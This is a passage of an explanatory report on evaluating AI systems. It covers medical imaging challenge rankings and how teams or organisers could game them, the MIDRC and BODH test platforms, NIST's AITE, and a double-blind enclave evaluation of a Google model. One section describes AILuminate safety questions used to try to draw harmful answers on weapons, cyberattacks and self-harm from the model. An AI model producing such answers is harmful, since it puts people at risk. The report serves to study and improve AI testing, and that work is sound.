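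| B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.77 | **0.85** | 2.0 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.82 | **1.8** |

Team A has the highest mean and team B the highest median. If the organisers instead rank the teams on each case and average the ranks, team C wins, because it comes first or second on every case except case 5. Its near-total failure there greatly lowers its mean but gives it only one bad rank.

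The organisers have to decide what matters for patients before they see the results, because no formula can determine which team should win. A surgeon who relies on the outline might prefer team A, which never fails badly. If a doctor checks every outline anyway, team C might save the most work.

Case 5 also has a large influence, because dropping that one patient moves team C from last place to first. The means become 0.80 for A, 0.81 for B and 0.86 for C.

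Maier-Hein and colleagues found similar effects in the real results of segmentation challenges held in 2015. They resampled the test cases at random and recalculated the rankings. When teams were ranked by the Dice coefficient, first place was stable in only 21% of tasks. In one task, two-thirds of the losing teams could have come first, depending on which single case the organisers left out.

The choice of metric also affected the rankings. The Hausdorff distance measures the largest gap between the software's outline and the expert's, so one stray pixel can ruin a score. A common variant ignores the largest 5% of distances. In one task, the team that came last of ten on the original came first on the variant.

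Reinke and colleagues, who overlap heavily with Maier-Hein's group and used much of the same data, tried 12 ranking schemes on each task. In 93% of tasks, at least one scheme produced a different winner. Some of this variation is expected, because the schemes mixed metrics that measure different things, and a team can be best at one and not another. But when they kept the Dice coefficient and changed only the averaging, the winner still changed in 33% of tasks.

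### Exploiting the rules

Team C in the example could also have won by not submitting a result for case 5. Some organisers ignored missing results when they calculated the mean, which would have raised team C's mean to 0.86 while the other teams' scores stayed the same.

Reinke and colleagues simulated this trick on 50 real tasks by deleting every result with a Dice score below 0.5. A quarter of the 396 losing algorithms would have come first if no other entrant had done the same. In 8% of tasks, every entrant could have won this way. The simulation used the true scores, which a real team wouldn't have, but the researchers argue that anyone looking at the scans could spot such poor outlines. In the actual contests, 17% of algorithms had results missing for some cases, though this doesn't show that anyone cheated.

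Organisers have even more opportunities to manipulate the results. About 40% of the organisers Reinke and colleagues consulted had not published their full ranking method before the contest. They may have had good reasons, such as discouraging teams from tuning to one metric, but an organiser could also wait for the results and choose a method that kept a rival out of first place. Organisers also have the test answers, so a team from their own institute could use them.

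These experiments show what people could do and are not evidence that anyone has done it. The remedies take little effort. An organiser can give a missing case the worst possible score, or disqualify the entry as PI-CAI did. Reinke and colleagues also want organisers to publish the ranking method and scoring code in advance and to make themselves ineligible for awards.

### Publishing the design first

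The main reform has been to make organisers describe their plans. Maier-Hein and colleagues listed 53 facts that a reader needs to interpret a challenge, and found that organisers reported 64% of them for a typical task. Only 36% of tasks came with an explanation of how the ranks were calculated.

For its 2018 conference, MICCAI asked anyone proposing a challenge to complete at least 90% of a form with 40 of these items. The 16 proposals covered a median of 100% of the items, compared with 53% for earlier tasks. Reinke and colleagues noted in 2018 that nobody checked whether organisers then followed their plans. *BIAS* (2019) turned the list into a standard form, with items ranging from the organisers' names to whether the challenge will be repeated.

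In August 2022, PI-CAI announced its preregistration, a public record of its design that used the BIAS form. According to its timetable, teams had been submitting since May, but the final test was still months away. The preregistration therefore came too late to prevent changes early in the contest, but it fixed the statistical tests before the organisers had the final results.

In 2024, an international group that included Maier-Hein and Reinke published Metrics Reloaded, a framework for choosing metrics. Researchers first describe their problem in a structured "fingerprint", which records properties such as the size of the objects and how serious different mistakes are. They then use the framework to find suitable metrics and learn the weaknesses of each.

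A tumour's size can greatly affect the Dice score. If software misses two pixels of a 400-pixel tumour and gets the rest right, it scores above 0.99, but the same error on a four-pixel tumour gives a score of 0.67. A contest on very small tumours that used only this metric would largely reward exact outlines, although doctors might care more about whether the software found the tumour at all.

### Leads that may be luck

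Better forms and metrics don't help much if the test has too few cases to separate the best entries. In *Machine learning for medical imaging*, Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022) examined eight medical imaging contests on Kaggle. They compared the winner's lead over the entry at the top-10% mark with a measure of noise, the spread of the differences between entries' public and private scores.

In five of the eight contests, the noise was larger than the winner's lead. In a sixth, on collapsed lungs, scores fell between the public and private sets by more than the lead, which suggests overfitting. Only two winners had a clear advantage. The noise measure somewhat overstates the uncertainty in the final score because it includes chance variation from both sets. But the comparison favors the winners, because their lead over second place would usually have been smaller than the lead used here.

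This is consistent with the earlier finding by Roelofs and colleagues that most Kaggle contests showed little adaptive overfitting, because a test set can be too small to identify the best entry even when entrants haven't overfit to it.

*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 segmentation and classification papers from the 2023 MICCAI conference. Classification means assigning a whole image to a category. More than 80% of the papers claimed to outperform earlier methods, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers tested whether the difference was statistically significant.

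The typical classification paper used 500 test images and reported a gain of one percentage point, or five images. Suppose the old and new methods disagree on 55 of the 500, and the new one is right on 30 of these and the old one on 25. If the two were equally good, the gap would have a standard deviation of about √55, or 7.4 images, so a lead of five could easily arise by chance. Without other evidence, there is about a 25% probability that the new method is no better. With 4,000 images and the same proportions, that probability falls to about 3%.

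Christodoulou and colleagues made a similar but more careful calculation for each paper. They estimated that the chance of a false claim was above 5% in 86% of classification papers and 53% of segmentation papers, and above 30% in 58% and 25% respectively. They concluded that a typical classification paper would need at least eight times as many test images to support a gain of one point, and a typical segmentation paper would need ten times the usual 62.

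A paper with a 6% chance of error counts towards the 86%, so that figure is not the share of claims that are false. The researchers lacked the papers' raw results, so they estimated from other datasets how often two methods succeed on the same cases. Their conclusions held when they varied that estimate.

Some recent challenges still use small test sets. DEEP-PSMA's *Training Data Now Available* (2025) shows that the challenge, hosted on Grand Challenge, had 40 final test cases and allowed up to three submissions. When entries are close, organisers could declare a tie or publish the uncertainty around each rank. Either is less exciting than naming a winner, and sponsors may prefer to give the prize to a single entry.

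### Organisers, entrants and sponsors

Challenge organisers often work in the same field as the people they judge. Until recently, many said nothing about the resulting conflicts of interest. In the survey by Maier-Hein and colleagues, only 6% of tasks had a stated policy on whether the organisers could take part. PI-CAI let staff from its organising hospitals and universities enter, but excluded them from the prizes and the final ranking.

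Winning teams can also become co-authors of the paper that reports the results. PI-CAI offered this to up to three members of each of the top five teams. Employees of Therapixel, DeepHealth and Lunit, three companies that develop imaging software, co-wrote the DREAM paper, and Therapixel's algorithm had won the contest. Co-authorship helps the organisers understand and combine the algorithms. It probably does little to bias the scores, which a computer calculates on hidden data, but it gives people with a product to sell some influence over how the paper describes the results.

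The sponsors in these two cases mostly sold computing. IBM and Amazon donated cloud services to DREAM, and IBM researchers co-authored the DREAM paper. Amazon also sponsored PI-CAI, whose organisers planned to award cash or Amazon cloud credits. A cloud company has little reason to care which team wins, so it is a less worrying sponsor than a scanner manufacturer that sold its own diagnostic software would be.

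PI-CAI received public money from the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme and Health~Holland, according to the organisers' announcement, *Primary Outcomes Published in The Lancet Oncology* (2024). Because it had several funders and a university host, no single official could easily suppress a result. Entrants could leave the challenge, but its rules did not let them retract earlier submissions or published results.

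Grand Challenge has also hosted tests of products already on sale. Project AIR compared commercial software for estimating bone age from hand X-rays and for finding lung nodules, to help hospitals choose between products. Such tests bring the platform closer to NIST's role and make it more important to know who paid for a test and who chose the cases.

### After the contest closes

A hidden test set still needs someone to maintain it after the grant ends. On Grand Challenge, organisers' computing budgets expire after five years by default. Unless the organisers find more money, later researchers may be unable to run new software on the old test set.

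Anyone can still submit to PI-CAI's tuning leaderboard, but the organisers accept software for the 1,000 final test cases only on request, with a short project description. This limits overfitting and lets them check later claims to have beaten the winners. They have closed the final ranking because its entries also trained on the private scans.

Other projects have reused the data. UNICORN, a benchmark for general-purpose medical models, includes hidden test cases from PI-CAI and several other challenges. This avoids the need to label new cases and lets researchers compare general models that have seen only a few examples with software built for one task. *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images* used PI-CAI's scans and AI system to study how radiologists perform with the software's help.

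Each time the test set is reused, developers get more scores from the same patients, and PI-CAI's newest scans date from 2021. Replacing them would be slow because, under the organisers' standard, a patient scanned today could not be included as cancer-free for at least three years, about as long as many research grants last.

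## National health-data platforms in the United States and India

Two publicly funded platforms are meant to last longer than a single imaging challenge by drawing on a continuing supply of patient data. The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), at the University of Chicago, has collected scans from American hospitals since 2020 and reserves some for testing. India's Benchmarking Open Data Platform for Health AI (BODH), which dates from February 2026, is designed to send software to the hospitals so that the data stays there. Neither has published many results so far.

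### How MIDRC divides its patients

The National Institute of Biomedical Imaging and Bioengineering (NIBIB), part of the National Institutes of Health, began funding MIDRC in August 2020 to speed up research on COVID-19. According to MIDRC, NIBIB specified that the American College of Radiology, the Radiological Society of North America and the American Association of Physicists in Medicine should lead the project together. Kinahan reported in *Centralized Imaging Collaborations for AI Readiness* that MIDRC had taken in 567,397 imaging studies by February 2025 and released 189,997 of them to the public.

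About 80% of the patients go into the public collection and 20% into the sequestered one. Baughan, Whitney and colleagues (2023), in *Sequestration of imaging studies in MIDRC*, describe what happens to each new batch:

1. Software checks whether a patient is already in MIDRC. If so, the new scans join the old ones, so nobody appears in both collections.
2. It sorts the remaining patients by hospital, type of scan, COVID status, race, age, sex and ethnicity. Each combination of these is called a stratum.
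3. Within each stratum, it assigns patients to the two collections at random, in a ratio of about 80 to 20.

This method, called stratified sampling, makes the two collections more alike than simple random assignment would. Baughan and colleagues tried it 2,000 times on a sample of 5,000 patients, 27.7% of whom were Black. The share of Black patients in the sequestered part varied with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, whereas simple random assignment would have given about 1.3.

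The method works badly for small groups. The six variables other than hospital already create 9,072 possible strata, more than there were patients, and a stratum with one person can't be split 80 to 20. For the 17 American Indian or Alaska Native patients, stratifying was no better than random assignment. Only three or four of them would be sequestered, far too few to measure how well software works for that group.

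### From a request to a score

MIDRC tests software on a random sample of the sequestered collection, drawn to suit the clinical question, the claim the developer wants to make and the patients the software is for. A tool that looks for pneumonia in elderly patients, for example, would need a different test set from one for young adults.

In Kinahan's outline, the developer submits a finished algorithm with a request for testing. MIDRC advises on the test, runs the algorithm in an isolated computing environment and reports the results to the developer and to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical software in the United States.

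The developer receives only a summary of performance, with no results for individual patients. This makes it harder to learn from particular mistakes, but it doesn't prevent adaptive overfitting, because the coin-toss attack described by Blum and Hardt works with overall scores alone. MIDRC would also have to limit repeat tests or keep drawing new cases. It had more than 29,000 sequestered studies to draw from by September 2023 (MIDRC, 2023), whereas PI-CAI had 1,000 final test cases.

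The FDA makes its own decision about each product, although two of its staff helped write the sampling paper and MIDRC has a working group on validation and regulation. Baughan and colleagues say only that sequestered testing could bring algorithms into clinics sooner "if accepted by regulating bodies".

The FDA may also require less evidence in future. In December 2025 it invited comments on a petition to exempt several kinds of radiology software, under certain conditions, from premarket notification, in which a company submits its case to the agency before selling a device (FDA, 2025). If the FDA granted the petition, developers would probably have less reason to seek an independent test.

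### What MIDRC has tested

MIDRC does not appear to have published how many algorithms it has tested on sequestered scans. Its spring 2024 progress report mentions 31 algorithms but lists them under development rather than testing, and gives no test results for them (MIDRC 2024).

*MIDRC mRALE Mastermind Grand Challenge* (Armato, Drukker and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 contest that is the best-documented test on hidden MIDRC data. Entrants wrote software to judge the severity of COVID-19 from chest X-rays. For each lung, a radiologist rates how much looks abnormal, from 0 to 4, and how dense the abnormal area is, from 1 to 3. Multiplying the two ratings and adding the results for both lungs gives a score from 0 to 24.

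More than 60 teams registered, but only nine algorithms reached the final test on 814 X-rays. The organisers used a form of weighted kappa that penalises large disagreements heavily to measure how well each algorithm's scores agreed with a reference based on the median ratings of three radiologists. The winner reached 0.885, while agreement between the radiologists' individual readings was only 0.68 to 0.74.

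This doesn't show that the software was better than a radiologist. The median reduces the effect of any one reader's mistakes, so anyone's scores would tend to be closer to it than to a single reading. A fair comparison would have measured other radiologists against the same reference.

The 814 X-rays also came from outside the sequestered collection. MIDRC first sets aside a share of each batch for use in FDA applications, then reserves contest cases from the rest and withholds them until the contest ends. So the contest shows that MIDRC can run other people's software on hidden scans, but it provides little evidence of how the permanent testing service performs.

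### Who pays for MIDRC in 2026

According to ProPublica, NIBIB awarded the founding contract without competition, in response to an unsolicited research proposal. NIH RePORTER lists $9.8 million for fiscal year 2021 and $4.2 million for 2022 under *Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC) for Rapid Response*. Another entry lists $1.5 million for 2024. These may not be all the awards, but they suggest the emergency money has shrunk.

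OpenGrants' copy of a federal spending record, *Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC) Year 3*, lists a contract worth up to $15.04 million with a date of 20 August 2026, which is probably when it ended. It isn't clear whether NIH has renewed it. In June 2026 MIDRC still named NIBIB as its funder and announced a grant from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a private philanthropy, to add data from two sites abroad.

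MIDRC has also worked since 2023 on a federal project to link biomedical databases. The American College of Radiology's chief executive expected the project to finish in 2026 (Smetherman, in *ACR FY27 Congressional Testimony to House LHHS Subcommittee*). RSNA's *Radiology Researchers Navigate NIH Funding and Policy Changes* describes turmoil in federal research funding, which may make other grants hard to find.

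Kinahan calls the testing service "a route for sustainability", and MIDRC hopes its reserved data will attract industry. If MIDRC charged fees for testing, it would depend less on annual budgets and more on the companies it tests. A testing service with only a handful of paying customers would find it hard to risk displeasing one of them, unlike NIST's face recognition programme, which has hundreds of entrants.

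### Sending the model to the hospital

MIDRC has to persuade hospitals to hand over scans. Federated evaluation avoids this by testing the model at each hospital and collecting only the scores. Public descriptions of BODH don't specify its software in detail, but a similar platform has a fully documented design. Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2021), in *MedPerf*, set out five steps:

1. A benchmark group, which might include doctors, researchers and patients' representatives, defines the clinical problem, the labelling method and the metrics.
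2. The group recruits hospitals. Each one prepares and labels its own data by the common rules and registers a digital fingerprint of them, so that the platform can detect later changes without seeing any patient's records.
3. Developers package their models in containers, as in the imaging challenges, and register them.
4. Each hospital downloads a model, checks that it is safe and runs it without a network connection. Someone at the hospital then looks at the scores and approves their release.
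5. The platform combines the scores and shares them according to the benchmark group's policy.

Testing a model on patient records leaks much less information than training it on them. In federated learning, a model trains on the records at each hospital, which then sends out the model's adjusted weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Karargyris and colleagues warn that those weights can carry patient data. In a test, the hospital sends out only a few agreed statistics, such as the share of healthy patients the model correctly identified as healthy.

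However, the design relies heavily on the hospitals to label their scans carefully, because nobody at the centre can look at the scans to check. A hospital can also decline to release a result, and developers may have a say in whether others see their scores, if the benchmark group allows it. Those options help to recruit volunteers, but a public body that wanted a trustworthy league table would have to remove them or at least list the missing results.

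The method of combining hospitals' scores can also change a ranking. Suppose a model finds 90 of 100 cancers at a large hospital and 5 of 10 at a small one. Averaging the two hospitals' rates gives 70%, while counting all the patients together gives 86%. The 86% figure better describes the average patient in the test. Small hospitals get more warning from the 70% figure, although ten cancers are too few to say much about any one hospital.

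### BODH so far

India's National Health Authority (NHA) and the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Kanpur agreed to build the platform in September 2024. The agreement covered federated learning as well as benchmarking, according to BioSpectrum India's *National Health Authority and IIT Kanpur sign MoU* (2024). Ang's *India to harness ABDM data to develop public AI* reports that it also provided for a database protected against "statistical dredging", or searching data until something looks significant. Dredging is close to adaptive overfitting, so the designers had at least considered that problem.

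The health minister launched BODH on 17 February 2026 (Ashoka University, *A National Strategy Takes Shape*, 2026). A month earlier, the partners had tried the platform in a five-day contest that drew 374 registrations. IIT Kanpur (2026) reports that entrants built models to estimate bone age and to detect cataracts and diabetic eye disease, and that the platform scored the models on "Golden Datasets". The announcement omits the scores, how many patients the datasets included and who labelled the data.

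IIT Kanpur also said in January that BODH was in place at the NHA and that the Indian Council of Medical Research was piloting it. Yet in May, Rediff's *How India Is Leading The Way In Health AI Benchmarking* (2026) still described it as under development. Based on this evidence, BODH seems to have a working prototype and one pilot. It is still only planned to test products nationally before hospitals adopt them, and it doesn't appear to have published a benchmark result for any product.

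A company does not seem to need one either. The national strategy launched alongside BODH only makes recommendations, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Trust, Diversity and Inclusion* (2026).

BODH builds on the Ayushman Bharat Digital Mission, a national system of health records in which patients consent to the exchange of their data. The NHA says that records stay where they are and move only with the patient's consent. But Millennium Post's *Health Minister JP Nadda launches BODH AI at India AI Impact Summit* mentions "central private test sets", which would require collecting data centrally. Both statements could be true if the patients in those sets consented. The public accounts don't explain whether they did, or whether a hospital needs consent to run a model on records that never leave it. Consent affects accuracy as well as privacy, because patients who consent may differ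 from those who don't.

Nisheeth Srivastava of IIT Kanpur, who led the work, expects BODH to replace randomised controlled trials as the default way for third parties to audit health AI. This goes much too far, because a benchmark measures whether a model's answers match the labels, which doesn't show whether patients do better when their doctors use the model. Doctors may ignore good advice or follow bad advice, and a trial can measure how patients fare as a result. BODH could reasonably screen many models cheaply and leave trials for the ones that pass.

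### Trainers, insurers and advisers

A platform that both trains and tests models can easily contaminate its own results. If a developer trains a model on a hospital's records and BODH then tests it on the same patients, the score will be too high. The score can still be too high with different patients from that hospital, because the model will have learned the hospital's equipment and practices. MIDRC prevents patient overlap by keeping all of a patient's scans in one collection. BODH may do the same for its private test sets, but its public descriptions give no rule for separating training patients from test patients.

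The training service also weakens the privacy claim. Millennium Post reports that the service ensures "total privacy" by returning only model weights, but Karargyris and colleagues warn about what weights can reveal.

The NHA's own role is more unusual because it also runs a public health insurance scheme that handles nearly 40,000 claims a day. Officials told Rediff that the benchmarking work should strengthen the use of AI in managing those claims. A buyer has good reason to want honest tests, since they help it avoid bad products. But an insurer loses money when software approves a false claim, while patients and hospitals suffer when it rejects a genuine one. If nearly all claims were genuine and a tool wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would flag almost 400 genuine claims a day.

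An insurer that also runs the benchmark could choose a metric that gives little weight to those 400. Publishing both error rates separately would make this visible, and a body outside the NHA could choose the metrics. Neither safeguard appears in the available accounts of BODH. IIT Kanpur brings some outside expertise, but it built the platform and is promoting it, so it isn't a disinterested check on the NHA.

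MIDRC's conflicts of interest are milder. The members of its three lead societies use imaging software and often work with the companies that make it. The American College of Radiology also has its own institute, which has promoted and validated imaging AI since 2017 (American College of Radiology), and a network for testing algorithms at clinical sites. MIDRC advises developers on tests that it then runs, and it offered the top two entrants in the 2023 contest help with the FDA process.

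The best-documented safeguard is a rule for contests. It bars anyone who helped organise the contest, labelled test cases or had early access to the test data from competing, along with anyone who reports directly to such a person. MIDRC's descriptions of its testing service include no similar rule for, for example, a radiologist who consults for a company that requests a test. Having three societies in charge makes it harder for people close to one company to influence the result, but this is a weaker safeguard than a written policy.

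### Old scans and new patients

Both platforms depend on data that hospitals collected for other reasons. Whitney, Baughan and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal assessment of demographic representativeness*, checked how well MIDRC's public collection matched the US census and official counts of COVID-19 cases. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance. For each category, such as an age group, let *s* be its share of the collection, *t* its share of the comparison population and *m* the average of the two. The distance is

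√(½ Σ *s* log₂(*s*/*m*) + ½ Σ *t* log₂(*t*/*m*))

where Σ means adding up over the categories. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. If one group made up 28% of the scans and 13% of the population, and everyone else formed a single category, the distance would be about 0.16.

By April 2023, the public collection held data on more than 55,000 patients from only nine sites. Black patients made up a much larger share of the collection than of either comparison population. The match with COVID-19 cases was hard to judge because the official counts lacked race for over 30% of cases and ethnicity for over 40%.

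These checks cover demographics but not imaging equipment. MIDRC's sampling separates CT scans from X-rays but doesn't account for the scanner's manufacturer or age, and the 2023 contest didn't select cases by equipment either. A collection could therefore match the census and still have no scans from the machines that hospitals will buy next year.

Stratified sampling can't fix this, and in one respect it makes the test easier. It divides each hospital's patients between the public and hidden collections, so developers can train on scans from the same hospitals that supply the test data. DREAM's Swedish mammograms avoided this overlap. Baughan and colleagues plan to vary the mix of patients deliberately, but sequestering every patient from certain hospitals would make the test harder. MIDRC's two new foreign sites would be good candidates.

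Software that scores well on the early X-rays might also do worse today because most people who catch COVID-19 now have some immunity from vaccines or earlier infections, which patients in 2020 lacked. MIDRC is turning to cancer and other chronic diseases, for which its older scans are of limited use. In the sample of 5,000 patients, nearly all the scans were X-rays or CT, and only 27 patients had an MRI.

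Federated testing could adapt faster, since a hospital can run a model on data from last month's patients. But models tested in March and September would then be tested on different patients, and one might score better only because its cases were easier. Hospitals would also have to keep a fixed set of older cases and run every model on both the old and new cases.

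## Two 2026 platforms for general-purpose models: NIST's AITE and the Singapore pilot

MIDRC and BODH test software built for particular medical tasks. In the summer of 2026, two projects began testing general-purpose models, which can attempt almost any task that a user describes in words or pictures. For its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), NIST asks developers to submit their models. In the other project, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and several partners tested a Google model inside a secure enclave, so that Google could keep its model private and the evaluators their questions.

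### How AITE works

NIST (2026) announced AITE on 27 July. A data provider gives NIST a dataset that nobody else can access, along with a task to perform on it, and learns how well leading models do. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on the same data. NIST runs the tests and publishes a leaderboard.

This could suit a laboratory or a fire service that has useful unpublished data but no staff to run a test. NIST also wants to eventually accept controlled unclassified information, a US government category for material that isn't secret but that officials must still protect.

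NIST's road map (2026) has four phases. In the first, NIST will accept a "very limited number" of outside tests and models, mainly to practise working with other organisations. It will accept a few more in the second phase and many in the third, and the fourth continues indefinitely. NIST hopes to eventually have hundreds of tests that run automatically. It has set no dates because the pace depends on its capacity and on how many organisations want to take part.

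### Three tests and one model

AITE opened with three tests, each of which combines images with written instructions.

The smallest concerns quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that can trap single electrons and might be useful in quantum computers. Engineers tune these devices by intuition and slow trial and error. The model receives part of a diagram of a device's electrical response at different voltages and gives the probability that it shows no dot, a single dot or a double dot. According to NIST (2026), an algorithm derived the correct labels from the physics, and four experts checked them.

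NIST scores the answers by mean squared error. For each image, it takes the difference between the model's probability and the correct one for each of the three states, squares the differences and averages them. If the image shows a single dot and the model assigns 80% to that state and 10% to each of the others, the error is (0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01) ÷ 3 = 0.02. If the model assigns 100% to a wrong state, the error is 0.67.

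The genome test concerns variants, places where a person's DNA differs from a reference sequence. The model sees an image of sequencing data and a list of variants that the image is said to show, and must decide whether the whole list is correct. Its score is the average of the rate at which it approves faulty lists and the rate at which it rejects correct ones. NIST (2026) chose difficult regions of the genome for this test.

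In the public safety test, the model looks at three frames from a video and decides whether they show an event that emergency services should know about.

At launch, NIST had results for only one model, an open-source system from autumn 2025 that it calls Example Model 1. The table compares the scores in NIST's *AITE Test Results* with those a system could get without looking at the pictures. Lower scores are better on all three tests.

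| Test | Items | Measure | Example Model 1 | Without looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 | 0.22 at most |
| Genome variants | 10,000 | Average error rate | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Public safety | 3,000 | Detection cost function | 0.07 | 1.00 |

On the first two tests, the model did worse than guessing by giving all three states equal probability or tossing a coin. Both 95% confidence intervals lie entirely on the worse side of the guessing score, so this wasn't bad luck. On the genome test, reversing every answer would have cut the average error from 56% to 44%. Hard images alone should raise the error towards 50% but not above it, so the model may have misread the question or followed a misleading cue.

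In *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, NIST warns against expecting a model to score similarly on new data and tasks, though it says some generalisation might become possible once there are many more tests.

### The price of a false alarm

The third test uses a more complicated score. A system that watches for emergencies can miss a real event or raise a false alarm, and the two mistakes have different consequences. The detection cost function gives each one a price and allows for how rarely events occur:

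cost = *C*<sub>miss</sub> × *P*<sub>event</sub> × miss rate + *C*<sub>false</sub> × (1 − *P*<sub>event</sub>) × false alarm rate

NIST (2026) sets the price of a miss at 1, the price of a false alarm at 20 and the probability of an event at 1%. It then divides the cost by 0.01, which is what a system would incur by never raising an alarm. The result is

score = miss rate + 1,980 × false alarm rate

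A model that misses half of all events but never raises a false alarm scores 0.50. A model that catches every event but wrongly flags one quiet scene in 1,000 would score 1.98, almost twice as bad as a system that does nothing.

These weights seem reversed, possibly because NIST swapped them by mistake. A false alarm makes a dispatcher look at three pictures, while a miss could leave a building burning. If a miss were weighted 20 and a false alarm 1, the multiplier would be 4.95 instead of 1,980, and the model that caught everything would score about 0.005.

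If the printed formula is right, Example Model 1 can't have raised any false alarms. Its score was only 0.07, and a single false alarm among 3,000 items would have added at least 0.66. Its only errors must have been misses, on about 7% of events.

That would also make the published margin of error far too narrow. NIST gives a range of 0.03 to 0.10, which it calculates by bootstrapping, or repeatedly drawing random samples from the test results. If the results contain no false alarms, neither can the samples. But by the rule of three, a model with no false alarms in 3,000 attempts could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, which would add about 2 to its score. With these weights, the test would need many more quiet scenes.

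### Where the model runs

In mid-August 2026, Example Model 1 was still the only entry in NIST's results. NIST can download an open-source model and run it on its own machines. Closed models are harder to test because the company must either give NIST a copy or let NIST send the test questions to the company's servers, where staff could store them.

NIST's public documents don't make clear whose computers will run the models. NIST accepts "any model that can adhere to the API", which could mean a company's online service or just a standard format for passing data in and out, like the interface NIST specifies for face recognition software. NIST also promises to protect submitted models as controlled unclassified information and describes its testing environment as sequestered, which suggests it expects to receive the models themselves. The three test plans specify the input, output and scoring,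 but not where the model runs.

If NIST requires a copy of each model, it may get few of the strongest closed ones. Testing through company servers can attract more of them, but NIST must then give up some of the secrecy of its test data.

Two other rules need clarifying. In the road map, NIST promises to test models on a first come, first served basis, but it doesn't set a minimum wait between submissions like the four months in its face recognition tests. Developers who could submit often could easily overfit to the quantum dot test, which has only 641 images. NIST also promises in one place to post results for all submitted systems and in another to display them for each "eligible" model, but it doesn't explain what would make a model ineligible.

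### The case for mutual privacy

The difficulty with closed models is that both sides have something to hide. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define the problem with sets. Let *P*<sub>M</sub> be the information that the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and *R*<sub>E</sub> the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. Let *P*<sub>E</sub> and *R*<sub>M</sub> be the same things with the roles reversed. There is a mutual privacy problem when

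*P*<sub>M</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>E</sub> ≠ ∅ and *P*<sub>E</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>M</sub> ≠ ∅

An evaluator and the company whose model it tests each need at least one thing that the other wants to keep private. For example, the evaluator may want to inspect the model's weights, which the company doesn't want a competitor to steal. The company may want to see the questions behind a bad score, but the evaluator wants to keep them private so it can reuse them.

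According to Bucknall and colleagues, a company may want to hide its model's weights, how it built and trained the model, what data it used and how its safeguards work. An evaluator may need some of this information, and may also need a version of the model without safeguards to find out the most it can do. The evaluator may want to hide its methods as well as its questions.

Bucknall and colleagues argue that most research on access has dealt with the company's privacy and neglected the evaluator's. One of their examples is ARC-AGI, the test used in the ARC Prize. OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on a "semi-private" version, which they attribute to the risk of exposing the fully hidden questions to the company.

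Mutual privacy seems necessary for testing closed models on data that an evaluator wants to reuse for years, as NIST does with its photographs, or on questions about weapons that nobody should publish. But calling it necessary for every kind of test is too strong. TREC releases its questions anyway, so it matters little if participants keep copies. NIST's face recognition tests already give both sides some privacy, but only because companies trust NIST with their compiled software. Bucknall and colleagues look to cryptography and special hardware for cases where that trust is missing.

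### How an enclave proves what it is running

A secure enclave encrypts everything in its memory, so even the computer's owner can't read it. The processor makes a new encryption key each time the enclave starts and destroys that key when the enclave stops.

Encryption isn't enough by itself, because the software inside the enclave could still copy the questions and send them out. The evaluator therefore has to know what that software is before uploading anything. Remote attestation is a way to check this from a distance. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, the technical report on the Singapore pilot, describe how it should work:

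1. When the chip's manufacturer makes it, the manufacturer burns in secret numbers, from which the chip derives a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise the chip's signature.
2. As the enclave starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the software.
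3. The chip signs a report containing these fingerprints. The report also includes a random number from the user, which prevents someone from passing off an old report as a new one.
4. The user checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with the expected ones. If they all match, the user sends the data over an encrypted connection tied to that particular enclave.

A fingerprint is useful only if someone knows which software it belongs to. Trask and colleagues therefore want every layer above the chip's firmware to be open to inspection and reproducible, so that anyone can build it from the public source code and get the same fingerprint. Users must still trust the manufacturer for the firmware. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength of an attestation depends on the type of enclave, whether the list of expected fingerprints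 is up to date, and trust in the manufacturer's systems.

### The pilot, step by step

In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google DeepMind announced on 27 August that it had tried double-blind evaluation with one of its own models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes two tests. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, ran the first with questions from MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks. Singapore's institute ran the second with its own unreleased questions. OpenMined, also a non-profit, supplied PySyft, the software that coordinated the two sides.

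In Trask and colleagues' design, one side starts and pays for the enclave. That side can switch it off but has no other special powers. Each side then requests and checks an attestation report. They can also exchange mock versions of the model and the test, so that each can write code that works with the other's.

Next, each side uploads its private material and its code. Google's inference code, which turns the weights and a question into an answer, could contain trade secrets, and so could an evaluator's scoring code. Each side may therefore black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. None of these functions can send data out of the enclave, so in principle each side can approve the other's code without reading all of it. The enclave runs the test only after both sides have approved the code, and it releases the results to the side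 they chose beforehand.

The pilot used one Nvidia H100 graphics processor on Google's cloud, in a machine whose Intel processor encrypted the main memory. Google streamed the model's weights into the enclave. AVERI used questions that no model had processed before, from the reserve set of AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark, to try to draw out harmful answers on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and hate speech. AVERI encrypted the questions, decrypted the model's answers afterwards, and had its own staff judge them.

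Trask and colleagues say very little about the Singapore test, except that the questions were meant to elicit content harmful in Singapore's context.

### What it found and what it cost

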